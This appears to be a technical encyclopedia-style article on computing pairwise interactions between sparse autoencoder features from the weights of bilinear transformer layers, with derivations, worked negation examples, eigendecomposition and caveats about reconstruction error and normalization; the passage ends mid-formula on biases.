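# Measuring interactions between sparse autoencoder features through bilinear weights

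## Bilinear layers, feature dictionaries and pairwise interactions

Measuring interactions between sparse autoencoder features through bilinear weights is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained neural network by the computations inside it. It applies to networks with bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of their input element by element. It also requires two lists of interpretable features, one for the activity entering the layer and one for the activity leaving it. Researchers usually get such lists by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that breaks the network's internal activity into a small number of recognisable parts. They can then rewrite the layer's weights so that a single number measures how strongly each pair of input features drives each output feature, which is not possible with the weights of an ordinary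 layer.

Most of the direct evidence comes from *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained small language models with bilinear layers, trained sparse autoencoders on those models, and calculated the feature interactions from the weights.

### From the MLP layer to the bilinear layer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, holds a vector for each token of text (a word or a piece of one), and its layers update that vector step by step. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. The layers that alternate with them, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately. Leaving out constant bias terms, a standard MLP layer computes

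MLP(x) = P σ(Wx)

The matrix W maps the input vector x to a longer list of hidden values, the layer's neurons. The function σ then acts on each neuron separately, and P maps the result back to the original size. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without σ, P and W would combine into one matrix, and the layer could compute only weighted sums of its inputs.

A gated linear unit (GLU) has a second input matrix, V:

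GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the unit for a convolutional language model and used the sigmoid function for σ. A sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so each entry of σ(Vx) acts as a gate that lets more or less of the matching entry of Wx through. They also described the version without σ, and credited it to Mnih and Hinton's work of 2007. That version is the bilinear layer:

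Bilinear(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

The layer remains nonlinear, because x enters twice: doubling the input multiplies the output by four. All of that nonlinearity, however, comes from multiplication.

Removing the gate's nonlinearity reduces performance only slightly. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated units in the MLP layers of a transformer, cutting the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by the third matrix. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for the bilinear layer and 1.636 for SwiGLU, a gated unit whose σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. Four shorter runs of the bilinear model varied by about 0.005, so its advantage over ReLU looks solid and its deficit against SwiGLU looks small but probably real. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated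 units, attributing it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison on a six-layer model of about 30 million parameters. With equal amounts of data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were nearly equal (1.337 and 1.336). Both comparisons used small models. The large model families PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A researcher who wants bilinear weights therefore has to train a model with them or convert an existing model.

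### Features and superposition

Reading a layer's weights directly would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing. In language models neurons mostly do not. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the text. Interpretability research therefore works with features instead, where a feature is a direction in the network's activation space that appears to stand for one interpretable property. On this view an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

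x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and uses one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

The same paper gives the standard account of polysemantic neurons. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than n features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because measuring one feature also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon so that neighbouring directions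 are 72° apart. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, projecting the combined vector onto one of them gives 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur in toy models, but warned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

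### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from a large sample of activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the two steps are

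z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂, and the distance that remains is the reconstruction error. The TopK rule goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Before SAEs for language models adopted it, many of them penalized the size of the activations, which encouraged zeros but also shrank the activations that should have stayed large.

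Each feature in an SAE has two vectors. Its encoder direction, a row of E, determines whether and how strongly the feature is active. Its decoder direction, a column of D, is what the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as this pair of vectors, on the grounds that detecting a property and writing it out are separate operations. The projection formula for bilinear weights uses the decoder directions of the input features and the encoder directions of the output features.

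The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and it normally has more entries than the space has dimensions, as superposition would require. Pearce and colleagues used dictionaries with four times as many features as dimensions in their main language experiments. A model with 512-dimensional activations therefore had 2,048 features, of which TopK kept 30 at a time.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that dictionary features were easier to interpret than the directions that comparable methods found. Later work has made such results harder to rely on. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.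 Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, who surveyed 138 SAE studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), add that an SAE may split one concept across several features, and that an inactive feature does not prove the information is absent. These doubts also apply to any calculation that starts from a dictionary.

Even if one SAE perfectly described the input of an MLP layer and another its output, they would show only which features were present before and after the layer, not how the layer computed the output features from the input features. This is because each SAE is trained to reconstruct activations at one point in the network, without using the layer's weights. Co-occurrence is not enough to establish a connection either, since the same text can trigger an input feature and an output feature without either affecting the other. Lamsiyah and colleagues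 illustrate the distinction with sentiment: a feature may predict a text's sentiment, or help a researcher steer it, without being what the model uses to determine it. Liu and Deng make a related criticism of the usual practice of labelling features by the passages that activate them most. These labels describe the contexts in which a feature appears, but not how removing it would change the model's computation.

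### Three degrees of nonlinearity

Closing the gap requires using the layer's own weights, and whether that is practical depends on the layer's nonlinearity. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, distinguished three degrees of nonlinearity. In a linear layer, a feature's contribution to the output depends only on that feature. In an additively pairwise nonlinear layer, its contribution is a sum of terms, each involving the feature and one partner, which may be the feature itself. In a fully nonlinear layer, its contribution depends on all the active features at once and cannot be written as a sum of pairwise terms. Sharkey did not mean the list to be complete. For instance, a layer that multiplied the outputs of three linear maps together would produce a sum over triples of features.

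In a standard MLP, even a single ReLU neuron can produce interactions among more than two features. Suppose features A, B and C add 2, −3 and 2 to the neuron's input when they are present. Alone, they produce outputs of 2, 0 and 2. A and C together produce 4, the sum of their separate outputs. A and B together produce 0 because 2 − 3 is negative, so that pair needs a correction of −2, as do B and C. Adding the single outputs and the pair corrections predicts an output of 0 when all three features are present, but the actual output is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The difference of 1 is a correction for the three features together. With more features, there can also be corrections for groups of four, five and so on.

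Sharkey's argument starts from the factor by which the nonlinearity rescales each neuron. For ReLU, this factor is 1 if the neuron's input is positive and 0 otherwise. The only general way to find it is to run the layer and compare the values before and after σ, which uses the computation one wanted to explain. In a bilinear layer, the corresponding factor for Wx is Vx, a linear function of the input.

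The consequence shows up in a short expansion. Take one hidden unit of a bilinear layer, with w as its row of W and v as its row of V, and an input made of two features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. The unit computes (w·x)(v·x), and multiplying out the brackets gives

a₁² (w·d₁)(v·d₁) + a₂² (w·d₂)(v·d₂) + a₁a₂ [(w·d₁)(v·d₂) + (w·d₂)(v·d₁)]

The first two terms are self-interactions, in which a feature's strength is multiplied by itself, and the last is the cross-interaction between the two features. If w·d₁ = 1, w·d₂ = 2, v·d₁ = 3 and v·d₂ = −1, the three coefficients are 3, −2 and 5. With both features at strength 1, the terms add up to 6, matching the unit's direct computation of (1 + 2) × (3 − 1). The output matrix P takes weighted sums over hidden units, so every output of the layer has the same form, with its own coefficients.

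A third feature would add one self-interaction and two cross-interactions without changing the three coefficients already calculated. No term combines three different features, however many are active. With 30 active features, each output direction needs 465 coefficients, 30 for self-interactions and 435 for pairs. This is a lot to read, but the list is complete as long as the active features reconstruct x exactly. The coefficients depend only on the weights and the feature directions, and the text affects the output through the activations a₁, a₂ and so on.

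### How the idea developed

Sharkey's note appeared in May 2023, when he worked at the AI company Conjecture. He was motivated partly by a gap in an earlier mathematical framework for transformers, which covered attention layers but not MLPs, although MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model. The note contains no experiments. It gives the expansion above for any number of input features, but it assumes a dictionary rather than learning one, and its suggestions for using the result, such as studying the largest coefficients or decomposing the whole array of weights, are openly speculative. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), a workshop paper from June 2024, turned the algebra into a working method. The method starts from a chosen output, such as the score for one handwritten digit, and uses the weights to find input directions that affect that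 output without interacting with one another. In a small image classifier, using ten such directions per digit kept the loss of accuracy below 1%. The language results were preliminary, and one of the leading directions for the word "swim" mixed contexts about loving to do something with contexts about putting on clothes. Pearce and colleagues suggested combining the method with SAEs in future work. The full paper followed in October 2024, with José Oramas and Sharkey as additional authors. For it, they trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of MLP layers in a six-layer language model, calculated the interactions between the two dictionaries, and identified a small circuit that reverses sentiment after words such as "not".

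## Projecting the weight tensor onto feature dictionaries

The derivation starts from a bilinear layer's three weight matrices (W, V and P) and two SAE dictionaries, one for the layer's input and one for its output. It has four steps: writing each hidden neuron as a matrix, combining the neurons through P, dropping the part of the result that cannot affect the output, and replacing the coordinates of the activation space with features. In the formulas below, c is an output feature, i and j are input features, and h is a hidden neuron.

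### The interaction matrix

A hidden neuron with row w of W and row v of V has the value (w·x)(v·x). Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over all pairs of coordinates of x, in which the product of coordinates m and n has the weight wₘvₙ. These weights form a square matrix, written w vᵀ, with wₘvₙ in row m and column n. The neuron's value is then

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ (w vᵀ) x

Pearce and colleagues call w vᵀ an interaction matrix, because each entry is the weight on one pair of inputs. As a running example, suppose the input has two coordinates and the neuron computes their product, x₁x₂. Then w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and the only non-zero entry of w vᵀ is a 1 in row 1, column 2.

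The layer's output y is a weighted sum of its neurons, in which neuron h contributes its value times pₕ, the matching column of P. To find how far the output extends in some direction e, one takes the dot product e·y. This gives neuron h the weight e·pₕ, and the matrices add up in the same proportions:

e·y = xᵀ M x, where M = Σₕ (e·pₕ) wₕvₕᵀ

If e is one of the output's coordinate axes, M is the interaction matrix for that coordinate. Stacking the matrices for all the coordinates produces the interaction tensor, which has 512 × 512 × 512 entries in the six-layer model that Pearce and colleagues studied. The matrix for any other direction is a weighted sum of these matrices. Researchers can therefore study what makes the layer favour one output over another by subtracting the second output's interaction matrix from the first's, as *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024)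 points out.

### Dropping the antisymmetric part

M still depends on an arbitrary choice, the order of W and V. Swapping them turns every w vᵀ into v wᵀ but leaves the layer's output unchanged, since the order in which their outputs are multiplied doesn't matter. In the example, the 1 would move from row 1, column 2 to row 2, column 1. Both entries multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output.

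To remove the ambiguity, one splits M into a symmetric part, S = ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(M − Mᵀ). Transposing A reverses its sign. But xᵀAx is a single number, and transposing a number does nothing, so

xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

The only number equal to its own negative is zero. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing for any input, and one can drop it without approximation. What remains is the symmetric interaction matrix

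Q = ½ Σₕ (e·pₕ)(wₕvₕᵀ + vₕwₕᵀ)

For the example neuron, Q has ½ in both off-diagonal positions and 0 on the diagonal. Only one symmetric matrix produces a given output function, so after this step each coefficient has a unique value. Symmetry also makes the eigenvectors described below much simpler.

### The projection formula

Up to this point the matrix refers to coordinates of the activation space, which usually mean nothing on their own. Leaving aside reconstruction error and normalization, suppose that the input is a sum of decoder directions, x = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of input feature i. On the output side, the SAE gives feature c a score of e_c·y, where e_c is the feature's encoder direction. Putting the sum into the formula for e·y gives

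score of c = Σᵢ Σⱼ g_cij zᵢ zⱼ

with

g_cij = dᵢᵀ Q_c dⱼ = ½ Σₕ (e_c·pₕ)[(wₕ·dᵢ)(vₕ·dⱼ) + (wₕ·dⱼ)(vₕ·dᵢ)]

This is the projection formula. For each neuron, the square bracket measures how strongly features i and j drive the two sides of the multiplication, and e_c·pₕ measures how much the neuron's value adds to the score of output feature c. Adding this up over all the neurons gives the interaction. (Anyone comparing this with the original should note a change of index: Pearce and colleagues put the output feature first when they define the coefficients and last when they sum them.)

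In the double sum, every pair of different features appears twice, once as i, j and once as j, i. Collecting the two gives

score of c = Σᵢ g_cii zᵢ² + 2 Σ g_cij zᵢ zⱼ

where the last sum takes each pair once. Sharkey wrote out the two orders as separate terms. The expansion in the previous section instead put the whole effect of a pair into one coefficient, so the cross-interaction of 5 in that example becomes 2.5 here and counts twice, while the self-interactions of 3 and −2 stay as they were. This affects how one reads a table of interactions. If a self-interaction and a cross-interaction both have the value 0.3 and all the activations are 1, the self-interaction adds 0.3 to the score and the cross-interaction adds 0.6.

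The size of a coefficient also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling a decoder direction and halving the feature's activations would leave the reconstruction unchanged but double every cross-interaction of that feature. Pearce and colleagues set all decoder directions to the same length, which makes coefficients comparable across input features. Encoder directions can differ in length, so a coefficient of 0.3 may not matter as much for one output feature as for another.

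A final step converts the score into the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues write this step as a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, but their SAEs use TopK, so a feature with a positive score is still inactive if 30 others score higher. The projection formula shows how a feature's score arises, but under TopK its activation also depends on the scores of all the other output features.

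If the layer has biases and computes (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + b′) before applying P, multiplying out produces terms that are linear in x and a constant, as well as the pairwise terms. Pearce and colleagues handle this by appending a coordinate to the input that always equals 1 and moving the biases into the weight matrices. The linear terms then become interactions between an ordinary feature and this constant. The constant vector that many SAEs add to their reconstructions can be treated the same way, as an extra input feature whose activation is always 1. The language models in the paper had no biases in their bilinear layers.

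### Why the two sides use different directions

The layer's weights act on the reconstructed input, which is a sum of decoder directions. The SAE on the layer's output then calculates each feature's score using that feature's encoder direction.

Using decoder directions on both sides would give a different answer whenever output features overlap. Suppose output feature A has the decoder direction (1, 0), B has (0.6, 0.8), and the layer's output is (1, 0), which is A at strength 1. The dot product with B's decoder direction is 0.6, as though B were partly present. The encoder directions (1, −0.75) for A and (0, 1.25) for B give the correct scores, 1 and 0. B's score is 0 because its encoder direction is zero in the coordinate that B shares with A.

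The encoder can completely remove the overlap between two features in two dimensions, but not among 2,048 features in 512 dimensions, because 512 dimensions are too few for every feature to score 1 on its own encoder direction and 0 on all the others. The SAE relies on TopK to discard most of the small scores that remain.

The difference between a feature's encoder and decoder directions varies between SAEs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between them. The similarity was lower for features that closely resembled another feature, as one would expect if the encoder has to compensate for overlap. Liu and Deng found the two directions closely aligned in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Pearce and colleagues started each encoder as a copy of its decoder and then trained the two separately. Using the wrong direction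 would change the coefficients little if the two were nearly parallel, but could change them a good deal at a similarity of 0.57.

For dictionaries without an encoder, Pearce and colleagues give a version of the formula that uses the dictionary directions themselves on the output side. This version measures how far the layer's output extends along each feature direction, including any part due to an overlapping feature.

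### A worked example with negation

In this example, the score of one output feature equals the value of the earlier neuron, x₁x₂. The input dictionary has three features: "not" with direction (1, 0), "bad" with (0, 1) and "good" with (0, −1). "Good" and "bad" are opposite ends of the same axis, which is a natural way to store a property such as sentiment.

Applying the projection formula to "not" and "bad" gives ½(1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = ½, and applying it to "not" and "good" gives −½. All three self-interactions are 0, because each feature lies entirely on one axis and the neuron's output is nonzero only for inputs with components on both. "Good" and "bad" don't interact with each other either, because they lie on the same axis.

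If "not" has activation 2 and "bad" has activation 3, the input is (2, 3) and the neuron's value is 6. The formula gives the same result, 2 × ½ × 2 × 3 = 6. Without the factor of two, it would give 3. Replacing "bad" with "good" changes the score to −6, and the score is 0 when only one of the three features is active. The output feature thus behaves like a detector for "not bad". Its score is positive only when both the negation and the negative word are present, and a positive word after the negation lowers it.

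### Coefficients caused by overlap

Real dictionaries have many more features than dimensions, so their features cannot all lie on separate axes. Suppose the dictionary also contains a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) that has nothing to do with negation or sentiment. The full set of interactions is then:

| | "not" | "bad" | "good" | unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
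| "bad" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "good" | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| unrelated | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.48 |

The unrelated feature has a coefficient of 0.4 with "not", nearly as large as the real interaction between "not" and "bad", and it has the only self-interaction in the table. These values come entirely from the overlap between its direction and the others, but they are still correct. When the unrelated feature is active alone at strength 1, the input is (0.6, 0.8) and the neuron outputs 0.48. Setting "not" to 0.6 and "bad" to 0.8 gives the same input vector, and therefore the same output. The coefficients reliably describe what the neuron computes, but a large coefficient does not show that training produced the neuron to combine those two features.

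In a full layer, the coefficient is a sum over 2,048 neurons, so training could make other neurons cancel an unwanted interaction, but it could not cancel every unwanted interaction independently. A symmetric 512 × 512 matrix contains at most 131,328 different numbers, whereas 2,048 input features have 2,098,176 self- and cross-interactions. There are about sixteen coefficients for each number in the matrix, so setting some coefficients to useful values inevitably makes others non-zero.

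Many of these values never affect the output, because a cross-interaction contributes only when both of its features are active. With 30 active input features, only about one in 4,500 of the coefficients contributes to a given output feature's score. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) makes a similar point about the SAE itself. It measures interference between two features as the overlap of their directions, times how often they are active together, times the average product of their activations when they are. Two features that overlap but never occur together have zero interference on this measure. Similarly, the coefficient of 0.4 in the table has no effect if the unrelated feature never occurs with "not". The self-interaction of 0.48 is more of a concern because it affects the score whenever the unrelated feature is active.

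Costa and Tolooshams also argue that SAE training can reduce the overlap that matters most, which is between features that are active together. In their analysis, an SAE whose encoder and decoder directions are identical, with fixed lengths and no biases, tends towards perpendicular directions for these features, but not for the dictionary as a whole. Their experiments on a 160-million-parameter language model supported this. SAEs with biases or independent encoder directions kept more of the overlap. Since Pearce and colleagues trained encoders and decoders separately, features active together in their dictionaries may not be close to perpendicular. Ranking interactions by coefficient is therefore only a first filter, and checking how often the features occur together requires running the model on text.

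### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

A table of more than two million interactions is too large to read, and without an input dictionary there is no table at all. Eigendecomposition gives a more compact description and needs only an output direction. An eigenvector of Q is a vector u that Q stretches without turning, so that Qu = λu. The number λ is its eigenvalue. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 with real eigenvalues, a result called the spectral theorem. In terms of these, the output is

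xᵀQx = Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ·x)²

Each term depends on only one eigenvector, so eigenvectors have self-interactions, equal to their eigenvalues, but no cross-interactions. Because the input's projection onto the eigenvector is squared, an input pointing along an eigenvector has the same effect as one pointing in the opposite direction. A positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and a negative one can only lower it.

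The matrix of the example neuron, with ½ in both off-diagonal positions, has the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½. The output x₁x₂ is therefore

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The following table gives the two terms for four inputs.

| Active features | Input x | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" at 3 | (0, 3) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
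| "not" at 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "not" at 2, "bad" at 3 | (2, 3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| "not" at 2, "good" at 3 | (2, −3) | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |

When only "bad" is active, both terms are large and cancel. Adding "not" moves the input towards the positive eigenvector and away from the negative one, so the terms no longer cancel. Looking only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly suggest that "bad" by itself activates the output feature. An output feature that requires both inputs needs a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs, because a single squared term responds to each input separately.

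The symmetric matrix of any single neuron with weights w and v has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, ½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|). The first is never negative and the second is never positive. An output feature that draws on 2,048 neurons could have as many as 512 non-zero eigenvalues. If a few eigenvectors closely reproduce its matrix, that reflects what the layer has learned, because it does not follow from the algebra.

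The feature interactions follow from the eigenvectors by

g_cij = Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ·dᵢ)(uᵣ·dⱼ)

so two input features interact strongly if both align with an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is large, unless other terms cancel the effect. For "not" and "bad", the positive eigenvector contributes ¼ and the negative one another ¼, which add up to the ½ found earlier. Pearce and colleagues suggest in *Bilinear Decomposition* that this partly resolves feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several features. Near-duplicate directions align with the eigenvectors in nearly the same way, so they show up as a group.

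Keeping only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the closest approximation to Q for a given number of eigenvectors. This approximation treats all input directions as equally important, so it may not be the best one for the inputs that actually occur. The eigenvectors of one matrix are also always perpendicular, whereas features in superposition overlap. Even in the two-dimensional example, one eigenvector is an equal mixture of "not" and "bad" and the other of "not" and "good", so neither is a feature. Pearce and colleagues warned in their workshop paper that one feature may be divided among several eigenvectors, or several features combined in one. The eigenvectors show how the layer computes an output, but interpreting them still requires a dictionary or inspection of examples.

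Pearce and colleagues tested the decomposition on a problem from an interpretability challenge whose answer was already known. An image classifier had to answer "true" if a picture resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. They trained a bilinear version of the classifier, took the "true" output minus the "false" output as the direction, and calculated the eigenvectors from the weights. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue was the target image, and the negative also counted as a match because the similarity to that eigenvector is squared. The result is a good check on the method, although the task suited it unusually well, since a single squared similarity was almost the whole solution. The result also depended on including biases, because the classifier needed a threshold.

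If no output features are available either, Pearce and colleagues suggest flattening the tensor into a matrix with one row per output coordinate and one column per pair of inputs, and applying a standard singular value decomposition. This finds the output directions on which the layer's weights act most strongly. In a digit classifier, these directions were no easier to interpret than the digits themselves. The leading direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, especially 5.

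### Computing cost

With 2,048 features on each side, the full set of interactions has 2,048³ entries, or about 8.6 billion. At four bytes each, they would need about 34 gigabytes, for one layer of a model with only about 33 million parameters. Dictionaries four times as large would need 64 times as much space. The interactions of a single output feature form a matrix of 4.2 million entries, which takes about 17 megabytes, so in practice these matrices are computed one at a time.

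Storing the whole tensor would also be wasteful, because all 8.6 billion entries can be computed from the dictionaries and about 3.1 million weights in W, V and P. *Bilinear*, a documentation page for software that analyses such layers, recommends keeping the tensor in factored form for this reason. Multiplying the input dictionary into W and V and the output SAE's encoder into P gives three matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 entries. Each coefficient is a sum over the 2,048 neurons. Computing the matrix for one output feature takes roughly 8.6 billion multiplications per ordering of the inputs, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. One can therefore process the output features one at a time and keep the largest interactions of each.

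The same three matrices can be used for the reverse problem of finding which output features a given pair of input features affects. This takes much less computation, because it needs only 2,048 coefficients and about four million multiplications.

*Bilinear* also describes how to symmetrise a whole layer at once by replacing each neuron with two neurons that square their inputs. This uses the identity behind the negation example, lr = ¼(l + r)² − ¼(l − r)². It doubles the number of hidden neurons but makes the two input matrices identical. The code on the page multiplies by 0.5 where the identity requires 0.25, so anyone who copies it should check the scale of the result against the original layer.

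## What is exact in the calculation and what is not

The projection formula gives an output feature's exact score, or pre-activation, when the vector entering the bilinear layer is a sum of input feature directions and nothing else. Apart from rounding error, the formula then holds for every combination of activations, including those that never occurred during training.

The output SAE's encoder works on the layer's actual output, so a poor output dictionary leaves part of that output undescribed but does not make any feature's score wrong. On the input side, the formula replaces the actual vector with a sum of features, so anything missing from that sum is also missing from the calculated score.

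### Reconstruction error

An SAE that keeps 30 features will rarely rebuild its input perfectly. Let x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ is the rebuilt part and ε is the error. Multiplying out the score of an output feature with interaction matrix Q gives

xᵀQx = x̂ᵀQx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQε + εᵀQε

The projection formula computes only x̂ᵀQx̂. The mixed term between x̂ and the error ε expands to 2 Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢᵀQε), so the error interacts with every active feature as if it were another feature. In a linear layer, the error would add one term that does not depend on which features are active.

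In the negation example, with "not" at 2 and "bad" at 3, the input is (2, 3) and the score is 6. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the input as (1.8, 2.4), leaving an error of (0.2, 0.6). The features then account for 1.8 × 2.4 = 4.32 of the score. The error's interactions with the two features add 1.56, and its interaction with itself adds 0.12, which brings the total back to 6. The error has 3% of the input's squared length, but the terms that involve it make up 28% of the score.

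Researchers usually report reconstruction error as a share of the squared norm, which understates its effect in a product. An error with 15% of the squared norm has √0.15, or 39%, of the norm. If it is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the feature term can be as large as 0.85 (in units of the input's squared norm times the largest eigenvalue of Q, ignoring signs), the mixed term 0.71 and the error's own term 0.15. An error of 15% is plausible, since the best-trained of five SAEs that Pearce and colleagues fitted to the output of an MLP in their 16-layer model had a normalized squared error of 0.15. They give no such figure for an SAE on an MLP's input, which is the one that would matter here.

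These values are upper limits. If Q has only a few large eigenvalues and the error points in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the error will barely overlap with the corresponding eigenvectors. But SAE errors are not random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits them into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. New SAEs trained on the linear part reconstructed it better and found more interpretable features than those trained on the remainder. This suggests that the linear part contains features the original dictionary did not learn. Such features would interact like any others, but the table of coefficients would omit their interactions.

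Including the error as an extra feature with an activation of 1 makes the calculation exact again. But the error's direction changes with every token, so its coefficients can't be computed from the weights without running the model. This is still a useful check because it shows how much of a particular score the named features explain.

An SAE can reconstruct an activation with little error and still find the wrong features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the vector perfectly even though two of the three are wrong. The projection formula would still give the correct score, since the layer receives only the vector, but it would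 attribute none of it to the third feature. In the paper's analysis, SAEs generally fail to recover the true features in full unless those features are extremely sparse. The analysis assumes that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so it does not apply directly to SAEs whose encoders are trained separately.

### Normalization before the layer

Most transformers rescale the vector before each MLP. RMSNorm, the version used in the Llama models, divides the vector by its root mean square r, where r² = |x|²/n for a vector with n coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the score becomes

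(1/r²) xᵀ(GQG)x

Replacing W with WG and V with VG absorbs the gains exactly. Leaving them out would distort the coefficients, since the gains differ between coordinates. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, but this step is linear, so the weights can absorb it in the same way.

The main problem is dividing by r². Because r depends on the whole input, including the reconstruction error, the normalized score is not a sum of pairwise terms with fixed coefficients. In the negation example, if a feature on a third axis is active alongside "not" and "bad" with an activation of √13, all of its interactions are zero, but it doubles the squared norm from 13 to 26 and so halves the output feature's score.

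On any one token, every pair's contribution to every output feature has the same divisor, so the contributions keep their signs, ranking and relative sizes. A reply in the discussion under Logan Riggs's post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, on the forum LessWrong, concludes that each weight's share of the output stays the same however the input is rescaled. Comparing contributions between tokens requires the value of r for each token.

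It is unclear how much this affects the published interactions. Pearce and colleagues describe the input SAEs as trained on MLP inputs in their main text, but label them "resid_mid" in an appendix. That name usually refers to the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) after attention and before any normalization. They modelled their six-layer transformer on Llama's design, which normally includes RMSNorm, but they do not say how the interaction calculation dealt with it. *FW Medium*, the model card that the account tdooms published for their 335-million-parameter model, doesn't include normalization in its list of architectural details. If the layer receives a normalized vector, the published coefficients are at best relative sizes within a token, and only if they include the gains.

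There is some evidence that the omission may be harmless. In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues removed normalization from a one-layer language model without affecting its validation loss, and reported that their interpretations did not change significantly whether they included or ignored it. But they described the tests behind these design choices as superficial, and results from a one-layer model are weak evidence about deeper ones.

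Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed normalization from GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to GPT-2 XL, whose cross-entropy loss rose by 0.03. Riggs, in *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, warns that the result may not carry over to gated or bilinear layers, since researchers have shown it only for MLPs with a single input matrix. A layer that multiplies two maps of its input has no overall limit on how sharply its output can change, and it may rely on normalization to keep its inputs in a safe range.

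A simpler solution is to train the input SAE on the normalized vector. The features then describe the layer's actual input, so the projection formula applies without the factor of 1/r². The division still takes place, but it happens before the SAE computes the feature activations.

### Biases

Biases add terms but no approximation. For a hidden neuron with weights w and v and biases b and b′, multiplying out gives

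(w·x + b)(v·x + b′) = (w·x)(v·x) + (b′w + bv)·x + bb′

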